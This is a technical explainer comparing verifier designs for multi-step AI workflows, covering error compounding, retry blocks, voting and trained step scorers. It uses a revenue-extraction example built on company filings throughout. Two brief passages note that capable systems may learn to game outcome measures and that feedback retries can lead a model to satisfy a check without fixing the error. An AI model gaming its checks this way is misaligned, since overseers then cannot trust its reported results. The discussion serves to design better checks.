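# Checking the steps of multi-step AI workflows: verifier designs compared

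## Workflows, verifiers and the ways a check can fail

An AI workflow is a task split into steps. A language model or a software tool does each step, and later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. A trace is the full record of a run, including every step's input, reasoning, action and output. A verifier is anything that judges an output: code, a proof checker, a trained or prompted model, or a person. Developers add verifiers because an error in one step can cause errors in later ones. For example, a wrong figure in an early step affects every later calculation that uses it, and the finished product may still look normal.

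Take a workflow that reports the combined revenue of three companies, working from the annual reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

1. Choose the right filing for each company.
2. Find the page that states revenue.
3. Extract company A's figure.
4. Extract company B's figure.
5. Extract company C's figure.
6. Go back to each table and note its unit (dollars, thousands or millions).
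7. Convert the three figures to millions.
8. Add them up.
9. Compare the total with last year's.
10. Write a short summary.

Suppose that each step comes out right 95% of the time when its inputs are right.

### How errors compound

A ten-step job is right only if all ten steps are. If each step is 95% accurate, the chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so about four jobs in ten contain an error even though each step looks dependable. In general, N steps of accuracy p all succeed with probability p^N, and this probability drops to a chosen level s after ln s / ln p steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that, once step accuracy is already high, small further gains produce large gains in length. A workflow's chance of success falls to 50% after 13 or 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, and after 69 steps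 at 99%. For the ten-step job, going from 95% to 99% per step raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent of one another and that no later step repairs an earlier one. Real systems break both assumptions.

The best evidence on whether errors at different steps are independent comes from a study of 2,518 runs by AI agents (models that choose their own next action). *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that errors cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

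Clustered errors need not lower the odds that a whole job succeeds. If all the errors in the filing workflow fall in one job out of ten, and every step in that job fails half the time, average step accuracy is still 95%, yet about 90% of jobs have no errors. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model" and predicts a similar pattern, in which runs go either well or badly wrong, with little in between.

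Evidence for the formula is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and reports that success decays faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks about four times as long (0.758 to the fourth power), but its actual rate was 22.2%. However, the ten-model average fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same increase in length, while the formula predicts a fall to about 34%. A real system could therefore do better or worse than the 60% baseline for the filing job.

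Repair also changes the picture. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, raising the chance of recovery per step from zero to 25% lifts survival over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. A simpler version with two states fits the filing job. Let a clean run go wrong with probability q = 0.05 at each step, and let each later step put a contaminated run right with probability r. The chance that the run is clean after n steps is then

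r/(q + r) + [q/(q + r)] × (1 − q − r)^n.

After ten steps, this gives 60% with no repair, 73% with r = 0.10 and 84% with r = 0.25.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends on their environment. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, a difference they attribute to failing tests and error messages that expose mistakes the agent's own reasoning misses. They present this contrast as directional because it rests on smaller samples. A filing workflow has little such feedback. Taking revenue from the wrong column triggers no error message, so a verifier has to catch the mistake.

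### Cost, coverage and reliability

Verification rests on the idea, stated in Ought's *Verifiers*, that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. But a verifier also requires resources and makes mistakes.

Checking steps adds expense and delay. A prompted model that rereads every step can cost about as much as the work itself, and the delays add up if each step has to wait for the check on the previous one. Human checkers are slower still. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts mark the faulty step in 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. By contrast, Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, trained a small classifier that flags suspect reasoning in 5 to 10 milliseconds, roughly a hundred times faster than a language model acting as judge.

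Coverage is the share of possible errors that a check could detect. Reliability concerns whether the verdicts are correct. A verifier can pass a wrong output (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten small open models (7 to 21 billion parameters) on 1,000 questions about 90 recent company filings. Each answer had to include a page number and a verbatim quote. An automatic checker passed an answer if it had the right format, cited a page the model had seen, quoted text that appeared on that page, and gave a value found in the quote. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025. The model quoted the right line but took its value from the wrong column, giving −2,874 (in millions) instead of the answer key's 3,145. The answer passed every check, which makes it a false acceptance.

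Scale errors illustrate a gap in coverage. XBRL US (2025), the American body for the data format companies use to tag their figures, carries an SEC staff notice about a company that reported a public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) of $78 million in its readable filing but $78 in its tagged data. An earlier SEC notice, *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), describes $800 million that became $8 billion. A check that compares only the leading digits will always pass such a pair, even when it runs correctly. Of the 944 wrong answers that Nandula's checker missed in the basic set-up, 57% were errors of scale or unit.

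A strict check can easily cause false rejections. Nandula's prompt asked for the complete line, but the checker accepted any continuous passage from the page. If the checker had required the complete line, it would have rejected 923 of 5,293 correct answers, about 17%.

Every error outside a check's coverage becomes a false acceptance, and the check can also miss errors inside its coverage. If a check covers 60% of errors and catches 90% of those, it stops 54% of wrong outputs and passes the other 46%. Widening coverage is separate from improving detection within it, and only wider coverage would help with the $78 case.

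Model judges differ widely in how often they pass failed runs and how often they flag correct ones. Rahman and colleagues gave several judges 600 software-engineering runs, 306 failed and 294 correct. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 passed 18% of the failed runs and flagged 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68% and flagged 17%. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than either, so these rates may be out of date, but a single accuracy figure would hide the same trade-off in any judge.

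False rejections matter more than their rate suggests because most steps are correct. Suppose a verifier with 20% false acceptance and 10% false rejection checks 1,000 step outputs from the filing workflow. About 50 are wrong, and the verifier rejects 40 of them. It also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of the outputs it accepts, 98.8% are correct, up from 95% before the check, but most of its rejections are false. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the workflow handles the 135 rejected outputs. Usually, it retries them.

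### Checking the outcome and checking the process

An outcome check looks only at the final result, for instance by comparing the reported total with a trusted figure. A process check looks at the steps, for instance by checking whether the number came from the right column and whether its unit was thousands.

The modern form of the outcome check goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each school-level problem and had a trained verifier pick the best, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They labelled the training solutions by final answer alone, and acknowledged that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Soon after, the research non-profit Ought argued in *The spectrum* (2022) for supervising process, because many important tasks offer no outcome to check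 and a capable system will learn to game any outcome measure it faces. A literature review, for example, has no answer key, so readers have to trust how the reviewer searched and screened the studies. Ought conceded that the history of machine learning mostly favours training on outcomes. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on the same kind of problem in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human working got 22.3% wrong. Among the correct answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed enough for the ranges around those two figures to overlap. The best system in the study reduced the rate to 3.4%.

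Advani gives an example of an answer that is right for the wrong reasons. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel, so an outcome check passes the answer. This does no harm if the calculation is used once, but a workflow that runs every quarter will use other numbers, and the errors will not keep cancelling.

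Advani measured how common this is in 10,734 traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The traces covered school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Three language-model judges scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By that standard, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

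Those rates depend a good deal on the scoring rule. It averages the step scores, so one wrong step fails a four-step trace (0.75) but not a ten-step trace (0.9). The judges were also older, mostly lightweight models, and their agreement with one another was substantial but far from complete.

Stronger models do better even on much harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 difficult physics problems. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. They count any false claim as an error, even one in an approach that the solution later drops, so some of the 24 may still rest on a sound argument.

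A process check that fails a run at the first wrong step will reject many runs that would have reached the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the documents still reached the right answer, in some cases because a later step corrected the error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also finds that most wrong steps in the traces of reasoning models play no part in deriving the final answer.

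### The first error and the decisive error

When a run fails, "the step that went wrong" can mean the first error or a decisive error. The first error is the earliest step in the trace that is wrong given its inputs. A decisive error is a step whose correction alone would have made the final result right.

Suppose the three companies had revenues of $120 million, $45 million and $60 million, a total of $225 million. In step 3 the model reads company A's revenue from last year's column and gets $110 million. In step 6 it returns to the table to check the unit, sees the column heading and corrects the figure to $120 million. In step 7 it reads company B's 45,000 as millions, although the filing states it in thousands, and the summary reports a total of $45,180 million. Correcting step 3, the first error, would not change this total, so the decisive error is the one in step 7.

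Zhang and colleagues formalize the second idea. Step t qualifies if replacing its mistaken action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The result depends on what "adjust" means. If it allowed unrelated later mistakes to disappear as well, correcting step 3 would rescue the filing job and every first error would be decisive. The word "alone" in the definition above rules out that reading.

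It also means that some failures have no decisive error. If the model had also misread company C's revenue, correcting only one of the two errors would not have fixed the total. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of 95 failed runs, and Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of theirs.

Even the first error is hard to identify. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, while Rahman and colleagues count only a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and that took the task off every path to a solution. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

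Wang and colleagues took 88 of Zhang's runs and compared the step that humans had labelled decisive with the step where the fault entered, meaning the step with the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. A Claude model marked where each fault entered, and no human checked its marking. The two steps matched in 40 runs. In 37, the fault entered before the labelled step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. In the other 11, the fault entered after the labelled step, mostly because that step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, like the 110 for company A.

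## Verifier blocks: a check after every step, with retries

A verifier block is a verifier attached to one step, plus a rule for what happens when the step fails. In the filing workflow, a block around step 3 would check company A's revenue figure before any later step could use it. Retrying a failed step helps only if the next attempt is likely to differ from the last.

### What a block contains

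What a verifier can check depends on the information it is given. If it gets only the output "120", it can confirm that the output is a number. If it also gets the filing page, it can confirm that the number appears there. If it gets the step's instruction as well, it can check that the number comes from the right row and year. Each addition lets the verifier check more but makes the check more expensive.

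The verdict can be pass, fail or unknown. "Unknown" is useful when the verifier lacks the evidence to decide, for example because the workflow never found the page with the revenue figure. Repeating the extraction would not help then, because the workflow has to go back and find the page.

After a failure, the block can run the step again with the same prompt, run it again with feedback on what went wrong, hand the step to a person, or stop the job. Many systems combine these, for instance allowing two retries with feedback before stopping. The calculations here put a block around all ten steps, and a later section covers workflows that leave some steps unchecked.

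### What retries gain and what they cost

Let p be the chance that a step is right on one attempt. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, and let f be the false-rejection rate. One attempt then has three possible results:

- The output is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability p(1 − f).
- The output is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c).
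- The verifier rejects the output, with probability r = pf + (1 − p)c.

Suppose that a rejection leads to a fresh attempt with the same odds. The chance that the block eventually delivers a correct output is p(1 − f) × (1 + r + r² + …), which equals p(1 − f)/(1 − r). Since 1 − r is the chance of acceptance, the accuracy of accepted steps is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)],

and the expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − r).

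In the earlier example (p = 0.95, c = 0.8, f = 0.1), 98.8% of accepted outputs were correct. With a verifier block around every step, the ten-step filing job succeeds about 89% of the time, up from 60%. Each step needs about 1.16 attempts on average, and about 70% of the rejections are false alarms. If a check costs as much as an attempt, the job costs about 2.3 times as much as an unchecked one.

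The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − f)/(1 − c). Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the odds from 19:1 to 85.5:1. A verifier that rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a multiplier of 1, so it adds work without improving accuracy.

Missed errors therefore reduce accuracy more than false alarms. If the catch rate rises from 80% to 90%, the ten-step job succeeds 94% of the time. If the false alarms disappear instead, it succeeds only 90% of the time, although it needs fewer attempts. A verifier with the rates measured for GPT-5.5 as a judge of software-engineering runs, described earlier, would bring the filing job to about 81% success, at 2.3 attempts per step. One with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would bring it to 66%, at 1.2 attempts per step. Those rates come from whole software runs, so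 they only illustrate the trade-off.

### When the same error comes back

Retries are often not independent of earlier attempts, although all of these figures are calculated as if they were. If company A's filing puts last year's revenue in the column where most companies put this year's, a model may misread it on every attempt.

In the extreme case, the step is always right on 95% of inputs and always produces the same wrong output on each of the other 5%, so its average accuracy is still 95%. If the verifier is a model whose verdict can change when it checks the same output again, and retries are unlimited, the step repeats the wrong output until the verifier accepts it. Every step ends up with the output it would have had without a verifier, so the job still succeeds 60% of the time.

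Stopping after three attempts makes the workflow abstain on some wrong outputs, but it doesn't correct any of them. The repeated wrong output has a 51% chance of failing all three checks (0.8 cubed), so about half of the wrong outputs stop the job and the rest pass a check.

A verifier written in code usually gives the same verdict on the same output every time, so a retry doesn't help if the step produces the same output again. If a rule wrongly rejects 10% of correct figures, it will reject those same figures on every attempt.

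The table compares these cases for the ten-step job. Its figures are rounded and assume that later checks work equally well after an earlier check has missed an error.

| Behaviour of errors and verdicts | Rule | Finishes right | Finishes wrong | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Each attempt is a fresh draw | Unlimited retries | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Each attempt is a fresh draw | Three attempts, then stop | 87% | 11% | 2% |
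| Outputs repeat, verdicts vary | Unlimited retries | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Outputs repeat, verdicts vary | Three attempts, then stop | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Outputs and verdicts both repeat | Any number of attempts, then stop | 21% | 3% | 77% |

Handing rejected steps to a person can raise the success rate in the last case. If the person always gets the step right, the job succeeds about 90% of the time, and the person handles 13.5% of steps. Retrying before the handover can lower the success rate. When retries repeat the same output but the verifier's verdicts vary, allowing three attempts first cuts the person's share to under 3% of steps, but the job succeeds only 78% of the time because each wrong output has three chances to pass.

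In real workflows, retrying a failed step falls somewhere between making an independent new attempt and repeating the same error. Developers can find out where a step falls by running it several times on the same inputs and counting how often the same wrong answer returns. If it returns often, a retry needs something new, such as feedback, another source or a different model.

### The ceiling on resampling

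Even when retries vary, the verifier still accepts some wrong outputs, so unlimited resampling can raise accuracy only to the share of accepted outputs that are right. With the same verifier, that ceiling is 98.8% for the average filing step but 53% for an awkward table that the model reads correctly only 20% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each problem has a small original set of tests, which they used as the verifier, and a much larger extended set, which they used as the ground truth. On HumanEval+ they drew at least 200 solutions per problem from most models, and on MBPP+ they drew 50.

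Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the small test set and failed the large one. Retrying cannot fix gaps in test coverage, so several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. For example, one problem asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

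The problems also varied widely in difficulty, which makes retries less useful than average rates suggest. Stroebl and colleagues model this by dividing problems into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% were easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests caught 75% of wrong solutions and never rejected a correct one.

With those numbers, 83.5% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are right. After one rejection, however, 83% of the remaining problems are hard, and only 37% of the solutions accepted for hard problems are right. In a workflow, solutions accepted after retries are therefore less reliable than those accepted on the first attempt. With unlimited retries, overall accuracy is about 72%, whereas the retry formula applied to average accuracy predicts 83.5%.

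More attempts can therefore also do harm. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best limit for the four Llama and Code Llama models in this test would be at most five attempts, even if computing were free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at ten times the benefit in their theoretical model, the best choice for almost every model was not to attempt the task.

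These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the best limit on attempts would differ for a current model. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose verifier sometimes passes wrong outputs. The experiment covers only plain resampling. A retry with feedback changes the odds that the next attempt is correct, so it can exceed the ceiling for a fixed prompt, but it can also lead the model to satisfy the check without fixing the error.

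### Programming a block

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) gave developers an early way to write such blocks in a few lines of code. DSPy is a Python framework for building pipelines of model calls. The developer writes a condition that a step's output should meet and an error message for when it doesn't. In a pipeline that searches for documents, two conditions might be that each search query has fewer than 100 characters and that it differs from earlier queries.

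If the output fails a condition, the pipeline enters a retry state. It adds one to a counter and calls the model again, with the failed output and the error message in the prompt. By default it repeats the step that failed, but the developer can name an earlier step to return to. When the counter reaches its limit, the `Assert` command stops the pipeline with an error, while the other command, `Suggest`, logs a warning and lets the pipeline continue with the faulty output. `Assert` therefore suits conditions that later steps depend on, such as a revenue figure having a unit.

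Singhvi and colleagues tested suggestions with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tasks, using 500 test questions. The gains were largest for formatting. In a task that involved writing quiz questions in JSON, a structured data format, the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 37.6% to 98.8%, and a combined score for quiz quality rose from 30.5% to 70.5%. However, adding automatically chosen examples to the prompt raised the quality score to 81.7% without any assertions, and the two methods together raised it to 87.2%. A better prompt can therefore prevent some errors that retries would need extra model calls to fix.

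Passing more checks did not always improve the answers. In the document-search task, the share of suggestions passed rose from 66.2% to 88.0%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. The conditions covered the form of the queries and had little bearing on whether the final answer was right.

In a tweet-writing task, retries removed many unwanted hashtags, but overall quality stayed at about 30.5%. The share of tweets containing the right answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and the share faithful to the source text fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the suggestions conflicted, so fixing one problem brought back another. Another possible problem is that the published code sends the faithfulness check "N/A" instead of the source passages, leaving it nothing to compare the tweet with.

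Later versions of DSPy replaced `Assert` and `Suggest` with two modules, `BestOfN` and `Refine`. Both score each output with a given function and retry until a score reaches a threshold or a set number of attempts runs out. `Refine` also generates feedback between attempts. The section on checks that run code describes interwhen, a newer system that steers models with rules.

In DSPy a person writes the conditions. In VeriMAP, the system presented in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planning model splits a task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one in advance. Some checks are Python code, and others are written criteria that a second model applies. A subtask fails if any of its checks fails. A cheaper model does the work and gets up to three attempts, with error messages or explanations after each failure. If all three fail,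 the planner uses the trace to make a new plan, with a default limit of five rounds.

False alarms add up under the strict rule. If a subtask has five independent checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, together they wrongly reject 23%. Xu and colleagues leave softer rules, such as giving some checks more weight, to future work.

With GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini as worker, VeriMAP solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The same kind of system solved 21.4% without verification and 29.0% with a general-purpose model verifier on each subtask, so checks written for the particular subtask helped much more than general ones. But GPT-4.1 alone solved 40.8% with the same tools, so on these problems the checks mainly made up for giving the work to a weaker model. On a hard programming benchmark, VeriMAP had a larger advantage over GPT-4.1 alone, 40.5% against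 36.5%.

Much of the benefit came from making new plans, since three attempts at a badly defined subtask can't fix its definition. With only one round of planning, VeriMAP scored 32.0% on the olympiad problems.

Planner-written checks can also do worse than general ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP correctly answered 64.6% of questions that require combining several news articles. The system with a general-purpose verifier answered 79.0%, and Claude alone answered 84.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a task, planning it well may be harder than doing it.

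### Checking each step against evidence

The filing workflow mostly reads facts from documents and combines them. The closest published test of a verifier block on such work is *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), built for questions whose answers depend on several passages. One model reasons in small steps, each taking one fact from one passage or drawing one conclusion from earlier steps. After each step, a separate verifier labels the type of error, if any, explains it and gives guidance. The model can retry each step up to three times.

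For one question, the model had to determine whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. It placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a place there called Eden. Another passage puts Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. SAFE's verifier detected the mix-up and gave the model feedback to correct the location. When the model checked its own step, it accepted the wrong location.

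Kwon and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from three benchmarks, with ten passages per question. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no verifier and 85.6% with SAFE. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. When the models checked their own steps, average accuracy was 75.2%, slightly worse than with no checking. The section on layering discusses this problem.

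Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% accuracy when the feedback contained only an explanation of the error, and 85.4% when it contained only guidance on what to do next. Adding the explanation to the guidance did not improve that model's accuracy further, but it slightly improved the accuracy of two other models.

This result makes it harder to say how much of the improvement comes from verification. In the lake example, the guidance contains the correct location, so the verifier does the step itself. It can also suggest the next step after a correct one. The five models' average accuracies ranged from 66.6% to 80.7% without a verifier and from 84.3% to 86.3% with SAFE, which suggests that the verifier supplied much of the skill. The verifier was also trained on questions from the same three benchmarks, and the test left out questions whose supporting evidence the researchers' software could not trace.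 A verifier for company filings would need its own training data and might do less well.

Stronger models gained less. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. These tests used only 300 questions, so the gains amount to nine more correct answers for Gemini and ten for GPT.

In SAFE, raising the retry limit above three brought little improvement and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. This fits the programming experiments, where most of the cases that remained after several rejections were hard. Kwon and colleagues also saw models ignore correct guidance and repeat the same mistake.

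The verifier processed about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 44 million for the model doing the reasoning, because it has to reread the passages at every step. Most of that text stays the same between calls, so storing earlier computations for reuse avoided 89% of the processing across the two models. Without this caching, checking every step of a long document task would take far more computation than doing the task.

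Many of the faults that SAFE found would not have led to a wrong answer. Procedural problems, such as repetition and irrelevant steps, made up 64% of all the faults it found. Correcting these problems can keep a model on course, but a workflow that stops after three failures should not stop because a step repeats a known fact.

An extension of SAFE shows the value of an "unknown" verdict. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to report missing evidence and write a search query. Retrying alone could not have supplied the missing passage. Models answered 44.9% of questions correctly from the incomplete passages, and 85.8% when the system retrieved new passages with the verifier's query. The test was small, with 100 questions per benchmark.

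### Voting instead of verifying

A workflow can also produce several candidates for a step and compare them, for example by scoring each one and keeping the best. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues (2024) had Falcon-40B write 40 solutions to each problem. The same model then checked every step for relevance, correct arithmetic and consistency with earlier steps. On school mathematics, the solution with the best combined score was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.2% for a random one. On a simple puzzle about coin flips, however, the best-scoring solution was right less often than the one to which the model gave the highest probability (64.0% against 72.8%).

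Voting needs no verifier at all. The workflow runs the step several times and accepts an answer because the attempts agree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on every step of a very long task. Their rule, first-to-ahead-by-k, keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all errors produce the same wrong answer, a step with accuracy p above 50% is right after voting with probability

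1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For the filing workflow, with p = 0.95 and k = 3, this gives a success rate of 99.985% per step and 99.85% for the ten-step job, using about 3.3 answers per step. The job's success rate is higher than the verifier block's 89%, but only if the attempts are independent. If 5% of inputs always produce the same wrong answer, that answer wins three votes to none and the job succeeds 60% of the time. A verifier would reject some of those wrong answers, but the vote doesn't flag any of them.

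Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi as their task, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt contained the rules, a complete strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

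Before counting votes, the system also discarded answers as suspect if they had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens. Long answers were often a sign of confusion. About 10% of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding an answer wastes little work when each call does only one small step.

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. To finish s steps without error with probability t, k must be at least

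ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p).

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a million-step run has practically no chance of success. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The total cost is approximately

(cost per answer) × s × k / [v(2p − 1)],

where v is the share of answers that survive the filter. A cheap model can therefore be the best choice even if it makes more mistakes, as long as it is right well over half the time.

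The formula also gives a lower cost for very small steps. If one call covers many moves, two answers match only if every move is the same. At 95% accuracy per move, giving each call 100 moves would raise the cost more than a hundredfold.

With k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all the cost came from the first three answers to each step. In an earlier trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times.

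Even so, some errors did repeat. In the full run, more steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes than would be expected if errors were independent. Filtering out suspect answers reduced the number of such steps. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The model often mistook the top disk on a peg for disk 14 when it was disk 2, and so chose an illegal move. The correct answer won, but if the model had misread the disk more often than it read it correctly, more votes would have made the wrong result more likely.

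The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model only has to follow it. Every step has one correct answer, and the system can compare answers exactly. A short description of the position gives the model everything it needs for the next step. Because the solution is known, the researchers could also measure the error rate in advance and use it to choose k. They acknowledge that a simple program can solve the puzzle, and present it as a test of reliability over many steps.

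They also tried a version in which models divide the problem themselves, voting on how to do it. It solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, though these problems still have exact answers.

Parts of the filing workflow meet the same conditions. When the model extracts a figure or converts a unit several times, code can compare the resulting values. The summary in step 10 has many acceptable wordings, so a vote would need another model to decide which summaries mean the same thing. If a table's layout misleads the model the same way each time, the attempts will agree on the wrong column.

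## Step scorers and generative verifiers

A trained verifier can reject an answer that every attempt agrees on, which a vote cannot do. A step scorer gives a step a number, such as 0.93, without writing out any reasons. A generative verifier writes out its checking before giving a verdict or score.

Researchers have tested step scorers and generative verifiers mainly by best-of-N selection, in which the verifier picks the best of many complete solutions, as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. A verifier block, by contrast, usually has a single output and must accept or reject it. Suppose a scorer gives correct readings of an awkward table 0.4 and wrong readings 0.3. In best-of-N selection, it would always pick a correct reading over a wrong one, but a block that accepts only scores above 0.5 would reject every reading.

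### Learning from human labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a step scorer at OpenAI on human labels. Labellers read model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but misleading step. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

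Labels on obvious errors do little to improve a scorer, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current scorer. Each contained at least one mistake that the scorer had missed. In a smaller simulation, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

The scorer is a language model that learns to predict the label after each step. In the simplest version, which has two labels, a step with score s incurs a penalty of −ln s if it is correct and −ln(1 − s) if it is wrong, and training minimizes this penalty. The penalty for a score of 0.9 is 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so training discourages confident mistakes. Once trained, the scorer can score every step of a solution in one pass, without generating any text.

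Lightman and colleagues built their largest step scorer from GPT-4. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. An outcome scorer, which gives one score to the whole solution and learns only from final answers, did slightly better than majority voting but much worse than the step scorer. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, the step scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

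The two scorers had different training data, so these results do not isolate the effect of step labels. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on identical solutions. Some models received step labels, others received one label per solution from the large scorer, and others received a label based on the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, probably because a negative label on a whole solution does not show where the mistake is. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference on easier problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small number of step labels in that study.

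Even the large scorer accepted some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five balls, each a different colour, to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The scorer accepted a step that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

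### Estimating labels by finishing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, especially for work that only experts can judge. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a model that finishes each partial solution several times. To label step 3, for example, the model starts from the first three steps and writes eight endings. A program then compares their final answers with the known correct one.

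The soft label is the share of endings that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending reaches it and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on about 440,000 solutions with hard labels.

Both labels measure the chance of eventual success, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Take two attempts at step 3 of the filing workflow:

- **A wrong step that gets repaired.** The model reads company A's revenue as $110 million instead of $120 million. In three of the eight endings, it later corrects the figure. The soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong.
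- **A correct step followed by a difficult one.** The model correctly reads $120 million. In all eight endings, it later gets company B's unit wrong. Both labels are 0, although the step is correct.

The small number of endings adds noise. If each ending has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the step's hard label is 0. Otherwise it is 1. These odds are the same whether the step was wrong but repairable or correct but followed by difficult work. The labels also depend on the model that writes the endings. A stronger model repairs more mistakes, so more wrong steps get a positive label.

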